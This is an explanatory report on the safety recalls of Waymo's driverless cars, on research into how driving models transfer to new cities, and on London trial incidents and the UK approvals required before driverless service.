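| Problem | Recall | Vehicles | Remedy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update | NHTSA is reviewing whether the update was adequate |
| Entering flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | No final remedy in the published filings |
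| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update and operating changes | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips | Waymo is working on a final remedy |
| Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update | Waymo had made the fix before it filed the recall |

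The vehicle counts overlap because each recall covers all or most of the driverless fleet. They include every car that had the software, whether or not it malfunctioned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the two November recalls.

### School buses in Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 because of media reports. A video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo car going around a stopped bus.

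The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo replied publicly that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

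Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why cars that were correctly waiting for school buses sometimes drove on. The software already had features to keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With that version, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on to get out of the way.

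So a change to prediction, a general skill, broke the car's response to one situation. Waymo rolled the version out widely in mid-September, and the first event it later traced to the fault happened on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had the fix by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The fix seems to have been incomplete. More incidents happened in Austin in January 2026, including one on 12 January and one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, is still determining the probable cause. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims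 Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The review does not establish that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) noted that Waymo has said it has received no school-bus citations since March. A citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents. Similarly, the 19 cases in Austin and six in Atlanta don't prove that the cars drove worse in Austin, because one district may have kept better records.

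Britain has no equivalent rule about school buses, so this fault would matter less in London. But the conflict behind it, between waiting for one person and not holding up another, is common there, for example when a car stops at a zebra crossing with a bus behind it.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. On faster roads, the software could slow for deep water when it should have stopped. Here too, the sensors and perception worked, and the error was in how the software responded.

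Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It did this through weather-related controls and map changes, which narrowed the operational design domain but did not improve the car's driving in water. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

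Restrictions like these can make a service safer quickly, but they depend on predicting where the hazard will appear. Flooding is easier to predict on a known low-lying road in a forecast storm than at a blocked drain on an ordinary street. London also has surface flooding, though lower speeds would give a car more time to stop.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at or near junctions where the lights were out, and some blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

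The software did have a rule to treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm what to do. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars that could probably have gone ahead waited for an answer.

Some invented numbers show how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and ask a question at half of them. Together they send 200 questions a minute. If 70 assistants are free and take 30 seconds over each question, they can answer 140 a minute. With questions arriving at rate *λ* and assistants answering at rate *μ*, the backlog after *t* minutes is

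*B* = (*λ* − *μ*)*t*

After 10 minutes, 600 questions are unanswered, and a car that sends a new one will wait more than four minutes. With 400 cars instead of 800, the assistants could answer quickly enough to avoid a lasting backlog. A small test fleet might therefore handle dead traffic lights well without revealing the problem.

California's Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the event. Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights have failed with less hesitation, and would improve its emergency procedures. The fix would need to be adapted for Britain, where the Highway Code advises drivers to treat such a junction as unmarked and proceed with great care. Britain has no four-way stop rule, so who goes first depends more on custom.

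### Construction closures on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The first cluster of closure incidents in its recall report occurred in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures.

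On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. Waymo paused freeway driving again, updated the software, and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone.

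The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's next recall report lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers reported. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly used the hard shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. An officer had to swerve in front of the car. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

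On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reported the DMV's view that this had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. The order applies only in California, not nationwide as the headline says, but Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in its other freeway markets too. It kept offering rides on ordinary streets, and specialists continued to test the cars on freeways.

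The DMV has set no date for lifting the restriction. It first wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare compared with more than half a million rides a week, but the DMV had good reason not to judge them by frequency alone, because workers in a closed lane rely on drivers staying out of it and Waymo had already tried once to fix the fault.

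These failures happened in Waymo's oldest markets, so unfamiliarity with the city probably doesn't explain them. Temporary road layouts are unfamiliar in any city, because a map that was accurate in the afternoon may be wrong by night. London has many roadworks, though few of its roads are motorways.

### Why large fleets reveal faults that tests miss

In their first months of service, new cities can benefit from everything the system has already learned, and may still contain faults that nobody has encountered. The autumn freeway incidents give a rough idea of how long such faults can stay hidden. There were 11 in 40 days, in a driverless fleet of about 4,488 cars. That is one for roughly every

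(4,488 × 40) / 11 ≈ 16,300

days of operation by a single car. If a fault in London were equally rare, a fleet of 100 cars would encounter it about once every 163 days. The chance that it would not appear at all in the 235 days between mid-April and early December is about

*e*^(−23,500/16,300) ≈ 0.24

The real chance could well be higher. Cars used for testing may drive fewer hours than cars in service, and the freeway incidents came in groups, which leaves longer gaps between groups. The calculation also treats every car as equally exposed, although many of Waymo's cars seldom used freeways.

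Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if seven of them pass a line of cones on the same night, a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the others, whereas seven human drivers would make mostly independent mistakes. Waymo can also correct all its cars with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers, but the school-bus and construction cases show that the first update isn't always enough.

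More local recordings might have helped the cars recognize closures, but data alone might not have prevented the other failures. The car in the flood had detected the water, and the cars beside school buses had often begun to stop, but the software gave too little weight to staying put. The recall over police hand signals, in which cars failed to remain stopped, seems similar, though Rivers does not give its cause. Engineers testing in London would therefore need to check both whether the car stops when it should and what it does next.

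They would also need to repeat those checks for each new software version, because a good record at London's zebra crossings under one version is only partial evidence of how the next will perform. Before August 2025, Waymo's cars had the same features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles but did not have this fault.

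## What do rival systems and research show about driving in an unfamiliar city?

Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for carmakers, has expanded from Britain to the US, the opposite direction to Waymo. Its cars have driven themselves in London since 2020 with safety drivers on board, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, and it launched in San Francisco in late 2024. Unlike Waymo, Wayve has published figures on how its software improved in a new country as it learned from local data. Academic researchers have run more controlled tests by training a model in one city and testing it in another. Both kinds of evidence suggest that driving ability transfers only partly at first, and that a modest amount of local information can recover much of what is lost.

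### One model and no detailed map

Wayve uses a single end-to-end network, and its engineers do not write rules for each kind of situation. Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* says the software needs no detailed maps, which the industry calls "HD maps". According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), the system produces a "safety map" and uses it to identify safe paths. This map describes the traffic at that moment, not the permanent layout of the street.

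Wayve trains its model on data from its own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, along with smaller amounts from carmakers and other fleets. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that the company can enter new markets quickly because it does not have to map the roads or write code for local quirks.

### From Britain to America, Germany and Japan

Wayve tried its software in the United States before training it on any right-side traffic. Performance was poor at first, but improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after another 400 hours, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Wayve collected the 500 hours in eight weeks. EV Magazine reported that the software then reached "parity" with its British performance, but Wayve's own press release, in Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, said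 only that it was "approaching" that level.

Neither account defines its measure of performance, so it is hard to tell how good the result was. A car that went from needing help every half mile to needing it every 20 miles would be 40 times better but still far from ready to drive alone. It is clearer that a model trained in Britain did not work as well in America at first, and that a few weeks of local data helped it a great deal.

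Wayve also tested skills that its software could not learn on British roads, such as handling four-way stops and turning right at a red light. The software passed more of these tests as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours. Waymo's manual driving in London may have taken about 10 times that long, but Waymo also needed it to map the city and check a system it plans to run without a driver.

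Wayve's next move, to Germany, was easier. In its first tests there, with no German training data, the software performed three times as well as it had in its first American tests. Wayve credits the variety of its training data, and its charts show that models trained on both British and American data made smaller errors in all three countries. But Germans, like Americans, drive on the right, so the model had already learned the most obvious difference from Britain. Waymo's driving in Tokyo, where traffic keeps left, may have given it a similar advantage in London.

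UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that Wayve's software also drove in Japan on its first day there and that its performance doubled within a month. EVMagz reported that Japanese recordings made up only 1% of the data at that point and 2% after three months. The later model performed 275% better than before in Japan and 150% better in Britain. If both figures use the same measure and starting point, it was 3.75 times as good in Japan and 2.5 times as good in Britain. General improvements to the model may therefore explain much of the gain in Japan, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for anything specific to Japan.

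### What "zero-shot" meant in 90 cities

In its broadest test, a tour of 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia, Wayve drove one model without retraining it. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. Before the tour, Wayve's test fleet had never driven autonomously in 62% of the cities. The company had only sparse data from partners for 47% of all 90 cities, and no data for 14%.

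Only about 13 of the 90 cities were therefore tests of zero-shot transfer in the strict sense. Wayve has since used the term more loosely. In a press release on the website of OTPP, a Canadian pension fund, it reported driving "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities, meaning that it had not fine-tuned the model for each city beforehand. The model could still have learned from recordings of some of those cities during general training.

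Even so, driving in 13 entirely new cities without a detailed map is evidence that Wayve's system can generalize. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the car drove, and Wayve published no takeover rates for those cities. The tour averaged about 110 hours per city, which is enough to expose common problems but far too little to measure the rate of serious crashes.

All of these results come from driving with a person ready to take over, and the London rides that Wayve (2026) offers with Uber also have one. The results therefore do not show that the software could drive safely with nobody at the wheel. Wayve's record also may not be a good guide to Waymo's move to London. In City AM's *Wayve*, the company called London "the most complex and the hardest use case". If that is right, Wayve moved from a harder city to easier ones, while Waymo is moving from easier cities to a harder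 one.

### Training in Boston and testing in Singapore

Academic researchers often use Boston and Singapore to study how driving models transfer between cities, because two of the main public driving datasets, nuScenes and nuPlan, cover both. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, as in Britain, so moving a model from Boston to Singapore is the closest public equivalent of Waymo's move to London. Singapore is the only city in nuPlan with left-side traffic, according to *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), so a model trained only on the dataset's American cities has seen no examples of it.

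Many of these studies measure how far a planned path is from the one a human driver took. If the model puts the car at (*x̂*ₜ, *ŷ*ₜ) at moment *t* and the human was at (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ), the average error over *T* moments is

*E* = (1/*T*) Σ √[(*x̂*ₜ − *x*ₜ)² + (*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ)²]

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained the end-to-end model SparseDrive only on nuScenes recordings from Boston, then tested it in three districts of Singapore. They also tried test-time adaptation, in which the model adjusts itself during the test. The table shows the path error and the percentage of planned paths that led to a collision.

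| Test area | Path error | Error after adapting | Collisions | Collisions after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The path error roughly doubled in Singapore, and collisions were at least 10 times as common. Adaptation recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy. All three districts have the same traffic laws, yet collisions were about five times as common in Holland Village as in Queenstown, so a citywide average can hide a neighbourhood where the model does badly.

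Local data helped more in *RoCA* (2025), which reports results for scenes where the car has to turn. A version of SparseDrive trained in Boston had an average error of 1.06 metres in Singapore. Fine-tuning it on the paths of human drivers there cut the error to 0.79 metres. RoCA's own method, which used local recordings but not the human drivers' paths, cut it to 0.80 metres. It also lowered the collision rate from 0.28% to 0.10%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 0.20%. Local recordings can therefore be useful even without examples of how people drive there.

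Part of the apparent drop in performance in a new city may come from inflated scores in the home city. Standard tests often include streets that also appear in the training data, and *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) shows how this overlap can raise a model's score. At one wide Boston junction without lane markings, every drive in the training data took the same path. Two models trained on those drives followed that path and scored 0.90 out of 1. When the researchers excluded the area from training, one model turned right, drove off the road and scored 0, while the other drifted left but still scored 0.84. This example was hand-picked, but it shows that a model with no map can still store a street's layout in its parameters, where engineers can't easily inspect or update it.

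### Which abilities suffer most?

Planning seems to transfer less well than recognizing what is in a scene. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained vision-language models on countries that drive on the right and tested them on countries that drive on the left. The models still understood scenes and judged where things were fairly well, but their planning got much worse, especially when they had to choose what the car should do next. This fits the expectation that Waymo's perception software would need less change for London than the software that chooses a path.

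The loss may also be concentrated in certain parts of a model. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) measured which layers of three vision-language models caused errors in new cities, then retrained only those layers. This method left a smaller gap between cities than other adaptation methods in all six comparisons, with 50–60% fewer trainable parameters. But the layers responsible differed between models, so the results don't indicate which parts of Waymo's model would need retraining.

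Others have tried to prepare models before they reach the new city. *CityGen* (2026) describes pretraining on synthetic images in the style of different cities, and includes a test of detection and planning in Boston after training on Singapore. To test the value of varied data, Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained models to predict driving scenes and gave them a "surprise" score on scenes from Miami and Austin, where lower is better. With 63,000 training scenes, a model trained on two datasets averaged 0.228, compared with 0.273 for one trained only on nuPlan. A model trained on 200,000 scenes from the other dataset alone scored 0.264.

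This supports Wayve's argument for diverse data, and suggests that recordings from Tokyo could help Waymo in London more than the same amount from Phoenix. But Jaiswal's models did not drive, and a model that predicts a scene well does not necessarily choose a good action.

### Why following a recorded path is not the same as driving

The path error has two weaknesses as a measure of driving. There may be several good ways to pass a parked van, and a model scores worse for choosing a different one from the human driver. The model's mistakes also don't carry over into later predictions, because each new prediction starts from where the human driver actually was.

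If a model steers one degree too far to the left at 20 mph, the car drifts sideways by about 16 centimetres a second. In an open-loop test, this hardly affects the score after one second, and the next prediction starts from the correct position. In closed loop, the uncorrected error would put the car almost 80 centimetres off course after five seconds, which is enough to hit a parked car on a narrow London street. The model's training data would also contain few examples of that position, because human drivers rarely drift that far.

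Closed-loop tests can therefore reveal much larger losses. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), Diffusion Planner, a model that learned by imitating human drivers, scored 89.87 out of 100 on the standard nuPlan test but 21.50 in Munich, where it had no training data. Traffic in Munich keeps to the right, as it does in Boston, so the side of the road can't explain the drop. The paper attributes the drop to complicated encounters with pedestrians that were missing from the training data.

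The best system in the study, CaRL, learned by practising in simulation and had a zero-shot score of 72.57. The runner-up, PDM-Closed, follows hand-written rules and scored about 48. The scores for Munich and for the wider test may not cover the same scenes, but the ranking suggests that imitation alone prepares a system poorly for an unfamiliar city.

### Learning a city from its map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether practice in simulation can replace recordings of local drivers. The researchers began with a model trained to imitate drivers in 3,200 nuPlan scenes from Boston. They then gave it Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, but no examples of local driving.

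Their method, called NOMAD, uses the map to create simulated streets and places cars on them, each with a destination. The same model controls every car and learns by trial and error. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. On its own, this reward could produce cars that reach their destinations in ways no human would, so the researchers subtract a penalty for abandoning what the model learned in Boston:

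penalty = 0.08 × Σ *p*₀(*a*) ln[*p*₀(*a*)/*p*(*a*)]

Here *p*₀(*a*) is the probability that the original Boston model gives an action *a*, such as moving slightly to the left, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that the new model gives it. If the Boston model gives an action a 50% chance, cutting that to 40% adds about 0.11 to the sum, while cutting it to 5% adds about 1.15. The new model can therefore change sides of the road if the reward is large enough, but training still encourages it to keep accelerating and steering like a human.

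The billion simulated steps took 72 hours of computing on one type of Nvidia chip. The researchers then tested the model in closed loop on 800 real nine-second scenes from Singapore. The table shows how often the cars reached their destinations and how closely they moved like human drivers on the realism measure from Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge. NOMAD's results are shown as a range because the researchers saved several versions during training.

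| Model | Reached destination | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, with the Singapore map | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Human drivers' recorded actions, approximated | 88% | 0.806 |

Most of the Boston model's failures involved the road layout. It left the road in 36% of all runs, collided in 4% and ran out of time in another 21%. NOMAD cut these rates to 0.9%, 0.7% and 6.5%. In a test in the other direction, from Singapore to Boston, a car kept to the left as it would in Singapore, drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on.

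The local map made a large difference. The model improved much less in Singapore when Wang and colleagues had it practise in a simulated Boston instead. They also trained a version on both simulated practice and recordings of 3,200 human drives in Singapore, and it was only slightly better than NOMAD. This suggests that Waymo's map of London may have contributed more to the quick start there than the recordings of how Londoners drive. Waymo funds Zilin Wang, one of the researchers, but has not disclosed whether it uses this method.

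The main gaps in NOMAD's training matter a great deal in London. The maps often lacked kerbside parking, so the model had too little practice with it. The researchers acknowledge that a map can't capture local driving culture, and their realism measure does not directly assess gestures or signals. Since the same model controlled every moving vehicle, it never had to work out what an unfamiliar driver intended. NOMAD is also far from safe enough for a real road. It collided in 0.7% of nine-second runs, which would mean a collision about every 21 minutes if ordinary driving consisted of scenes like these.

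### What academic results leave out

These experiments probably exaggerate how badly Waymo's software would have done in London without local data, because their models were trained on so little driving. Wang and colleagues used 3,200 training scenes, which total eight hours, and the Boston part of the nuScenes training set is only about two hours. Waymo's scaling study used about 56,000 times as much driving as Wang and colleagues did.

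A model trained on so little data drives badly even in the city where the data was recorded. Wang and colleagues' imitation model failed in 45% of its Singapore runs when trained on Singapore data, compared with 58% when trained on Boston data. So only 13 percentage points of the Boston model's failure rate clearly came from the change of city. Larger and more varied recordings would probably reduce both kinds of failure, because they would include more unusual junctions and more ways of recovering from a mistake.

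The experiments are also easier than real driving in some respects. Wang and colleagues gave their model the exact positions of nearby vehicles, so it never had to detect, for example, a cyclist in the dark. The academic results are therefore better evidence of what goes wrong in a new city than of how often it would go wrong for Waymo.

### Do detailed maps and extra sensors help?

Wayve and Waymo both use end-to-end learning, but Waymo adds detailed maps and a validation layer because it doubts that end-to-end models are safe enough by themselves. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters, in an article Claims Journal published, that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system becomes "brittle" when something unexpected happens. In *Shift & Drift*, the rule-based system lost to one that had learned by practice but beat the systems that only imitated people, so rules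 are not necessarily worse than learning in an unfamiliar place.

Wayve's strongest argument for driving without detailed maps is scale. At 10 mph, 24 cars could cover the roughly 2,000 miles of road in Waymo's London test area in a little over eight hours. Even with repeat visits and many hours of checking, a taxi company could manage that. But Wayve wants to sell its software to carmakers, whose customers drive anywhere, and Great Britain has about 250,000 miles of road. Mapping all of it in detail and keeping the map current would be a much bigger job.

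For a taxi in one city, the main argument for a map is that it gives the car another source of information if a lorry hides a stop line or snow covers the lane markings. A map also makes some of the system's knowledge easy to inspect and correct. That is harder with Wayve's model, and Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Wayve's customer Nissan, told Reuters that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

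Roadworks can make a map wrong overnight, which is the main argument against relying on one. A good map could also hide weak generalization, because a car might drive well on mapped streets but badly once they change. But a company can use maps to train a system without the car depending on them on the road. NOMAD's results suggest that practising on maps of a new city could help even a system like Wayve's, which drives without a map.

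Unlike Tesla, Wayve is open to using several types of sensor. Its software can work with many combinations, and EVMagz reported that Nissan plans to use it with lidar. Extra sensors help most when their weaknesses differ, for example when lidar detects a pedestrian in the dark whom the cameras miss. They also add cost, and a model that has learned to depend on lidar may not transfer easily to a cheaper car. Wayve found that moving its software to a new type of vehicle required local work similar to that needed for a new country. Performance improved eightfold after 100 hours of data from the new vehicle.

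Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but that he would not call either technology safer. The public evidence supports his caution. Waymo has a long rider-only record with maps and lidar, while Wayve's published transfer results all come from supervised driving. Waymo's record shows that its system can work at scale, but not how much the maps or lidar contributed.

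Engineers could test this by driving the same software through the same unfamiliar streets with the detailed map, without it, and with a map a few weeks out of date. Waymo's case would be much stronger if takeovers rose sharply without the map but barely changed with the old one, while Wayve's would be much stronger if the old map caused more trouble than having none. Engineers could also test how much lidar helps by rerunning recordings from rainy nights without the lidar data and counting the pedestrians the system detected too late. Waymo has run such comparisons but published only its overall conclusion.

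Comparing the two companies directly would be harder, because a cautious specialist takes over more often than a relaxed one. Independent assessors would need to apply the same definition of a necessary takeover to both fleets on the same London streets. They would also need to record how many hours of local data, mapping and engineering each company had used to reach its results.

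## How has the London testing gone since April, and why is a person still at the wheel?

Waymo has published no figures on how its software drives in London. The public record consists of company statements, a few sightings, residents' complaints and evidence to the London Assembly, some of which concerns other companies or San Francisco. This is too little to tell whether the cars could drive alone. Even if they could, British law requires a person who can take over unless the company holds the necessary approvals, and no company was known to hold them by early December 2026.

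### What companies have to publish about their tests

Companies can test self-driving cars on British roads without a special permit, as long as they follow ordinary traffic law. The government's code of practice for trials is not legally binding, though a court may consider whether a company followed it. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the Department for Transport to the Assembly's transport committee, summarizes the code's guidance. Companies should write a safety case (a documented argument that the trial is safe enough), record data from their cars, and help to share "safety-relevant information".

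Connick mentioned no duty to publish test miles or takeovers. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has written its own guidance for trials but cannot block them. The national code allows testing "without additional local permissions", according to an official response quoted by TaxiPoint, a trade publication for taxi drivers.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, has for years published the test miles and takeovers that companies report to it. These counts are a poor way to compare companies, but a steady fall in one company's takeover rate in one city would be a useful sign of progress. Londoners have no such figures for Waymo.

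A company that gets a British permit to carry passengers will have to publish reports on its service, particularly on how it serves older and disabled people and keeps passengers safe. Those reports will start only after regulators decide whether the specialist can leave.

### Reports of hesitant cars

Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly Transport Committee, wrote in the foreword to its October report that members had heard about "vehicle hesitancy and unexpected manoeuvres causing risk". She did not name a company or a city in the foreword. Some of the evidence may concern American streets, because one witness, Jeff Tumlin, ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there.

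The transport writer Christian Wolmar reports in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026) that Tumlin told the committee driverless cars had increased congestion, largely because they were so cautious that they often got stuck in the middle of the road. Some of this experience may be out of date or involve other companies. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, and Waymo has changed its software many times since then.

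Wolmar, who has written a book arguing against driverless cars, also described a London test car. He cycled past it while it was stuck in the middle of a single-lane, one-way road. He guessed that it had stopped because it could not determine whether a car that was parking was an obstacle, but a specialist may have been driving or may have chosen to wait. Wolmar did not name the company. The cab driver Phil Farrelly described two self-driving cars facing each other near Tower Bridge, but his account does not identify the company either.

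Both sightings are the kind of trouble one would expect on streets where drivers have to negotiate with each other. But people are more likely to remember a car that blocked the road than one that got through, so the sightings don't show how common the problem is.

The length of each stop matters as well as the number of stops. If *λ* vehicles a minute arrive behind a car that blocks the road for *t* minutes, their total delay, leaving out the time the queue takes to clear, is about

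½*λt*²

If five vehicles arrive each minute, a one-minute stop causes 2.5 vehicle-minutes of delay and a two-minute stop causes 10. One long stop can therefore delay traffic as much as several short ones. TfL would learn more about congestion from a count of stops longer than, say, 30 seconds than from the crash record, but Waymo has not published such a count for London.

### The police cordon in Harlesden

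In April, a Waymo car drove through a cordon that police had set up on Harlesden High Street, in north-west London, after two people were stabbed. According to Highways News' *Trial and error* (2026), Waymo said that a specialist was driving the car manually at the time. The driver was suspended pending an investigation.

If Waymo's account is right, one of the people it relies on to catch the software's mistakes made a mistake, and the incident provides no evidence about how the software handles a cordon. The suspension alone doesn't prove that the specialist was driving, because a company might also suspend a specialist who failed to stop the software. The car's records would show whether the specialist or the software was driving, but Waymo has not published them.

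Engineers could still run the software on the recording to check whether it would have stopped, but Waymo has not disclosed whether they did.

The Brent Green Party responded with a petition asking London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, to suspend the trial. The party argued that the cars "do not meet the minimum safety standards", but an error by a human driver does not show that. It also argued that anyone else who drove through a cordon might face prosecution, which is a fair point because a specialist driving manually has the same legal duties as any other driver.

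### The dead end in Elder Street

Elder Street is a narrow road in Spitalfields, on the edge of Shoreditch, with a metal gate that blocks through traffic. Footage from 4:15 one morning shows a Waymo car mounting the kerb as it tried to reverse out. Residents told reporters it was one of three such incidents in a week. Highways News' *Spitalfields residents being regularly woken by ‘lost’ Waymo vehicles*, citing the Daily Telegraph, later reported that Waymo cars had been driving up and down the street for more than a month.

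These reports do not show whether a specialist or the software was driving, and Waymo's explanations are consistent with either. A spokesperson said the company wanted "to validate our technology on roads across the city", which sounds like a test of the software. Panigrahi told Koopman the reason was data collection, which happens whether a specialist or the software is driving.

If the software was driving, mounting the kerb suggests it was clumsy at low speed. If a specialist was driving, the mistake may have had more to do with handling a left-hand-drive car in the dark. Some reversing was probably unavoidable in either case, because a Jaguar I-Pace needs about 12 metres to turn around in one sweep and few old streets are that wide.

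The repeated visits are more informative than the kerb, because something kept sending cars to a street that ended in a gate. Waymo's map may have wrongly shown the street as open, or its staff may have planned to cover every street without considering the neighbours. Neither the mapping error nor the planning error would mean that the driving model had failed to adapt to London.

Waymo's limits on driving on Elder Street help the residents but do not make the cars better at getting out of dead ends, which are common in London.

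Only two of the six reports in the table clearly concern Waymo's cars in London, and neither establishes that the software was driving.

| What people reported | Place | Company | Who was driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car stuck behind someone parking | London | Not named | Not established |
| Two cars facing each other near Tower Bridge | London | Not named | Apparently software, until safety drivers took over |
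| Hesitancy and unexpected manoeuvres | Not named in the foreword | Not named in the foreword | Not established |
| Congestion caused by overcautious cars | San Francisco | Not named | Software |
| A car driving through a police cordon | Harlesden, London | Waymo | A specialist, according to Waymo |
| Repeated reversing in a dead end | Elder Street, London | Waymo | Not established |

### What the law requires before the person can leave

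Every trial needs a licensed person, so a company that wants to carry passengers without one has to use the route that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created. The Act requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

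Competence also involves more than avoiding crashes. British driving examiners can mark a learner down for undue hesitation, so a car that never hit anything but often blocked the road might still be less competent than the standard implies.

The full system under the Act is due in the second half of 2027, according to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026). Until then, companies can apply to run pilot services under regulations that took effect on 15 May 2026. The table shows the three approvals a company needs for a driverless pilot in London. The descriptions draw on *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026), and most of the latest positions come from FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride*, a page on a forecasting site.

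| Approval | Who decides | What it covers | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle listing | Vehicle Certification Agency | Whether the vehicle can safely drive itself in London's conditions | No listing by early November |
| Automated passenger services (APS) permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) | Whether the company may run the service | No permit by early November |
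| Local consent | TfL | Whether London accepts the service | No request from the DVSA by 21 October |

The vehicle listing is the most technical step. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, promised "stringent safety assessments" where required, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025). Another minister, Lilian Greenwood, told the cycling news site road.cc and others at a Waymo launch event that the standards would include protection from hacking.

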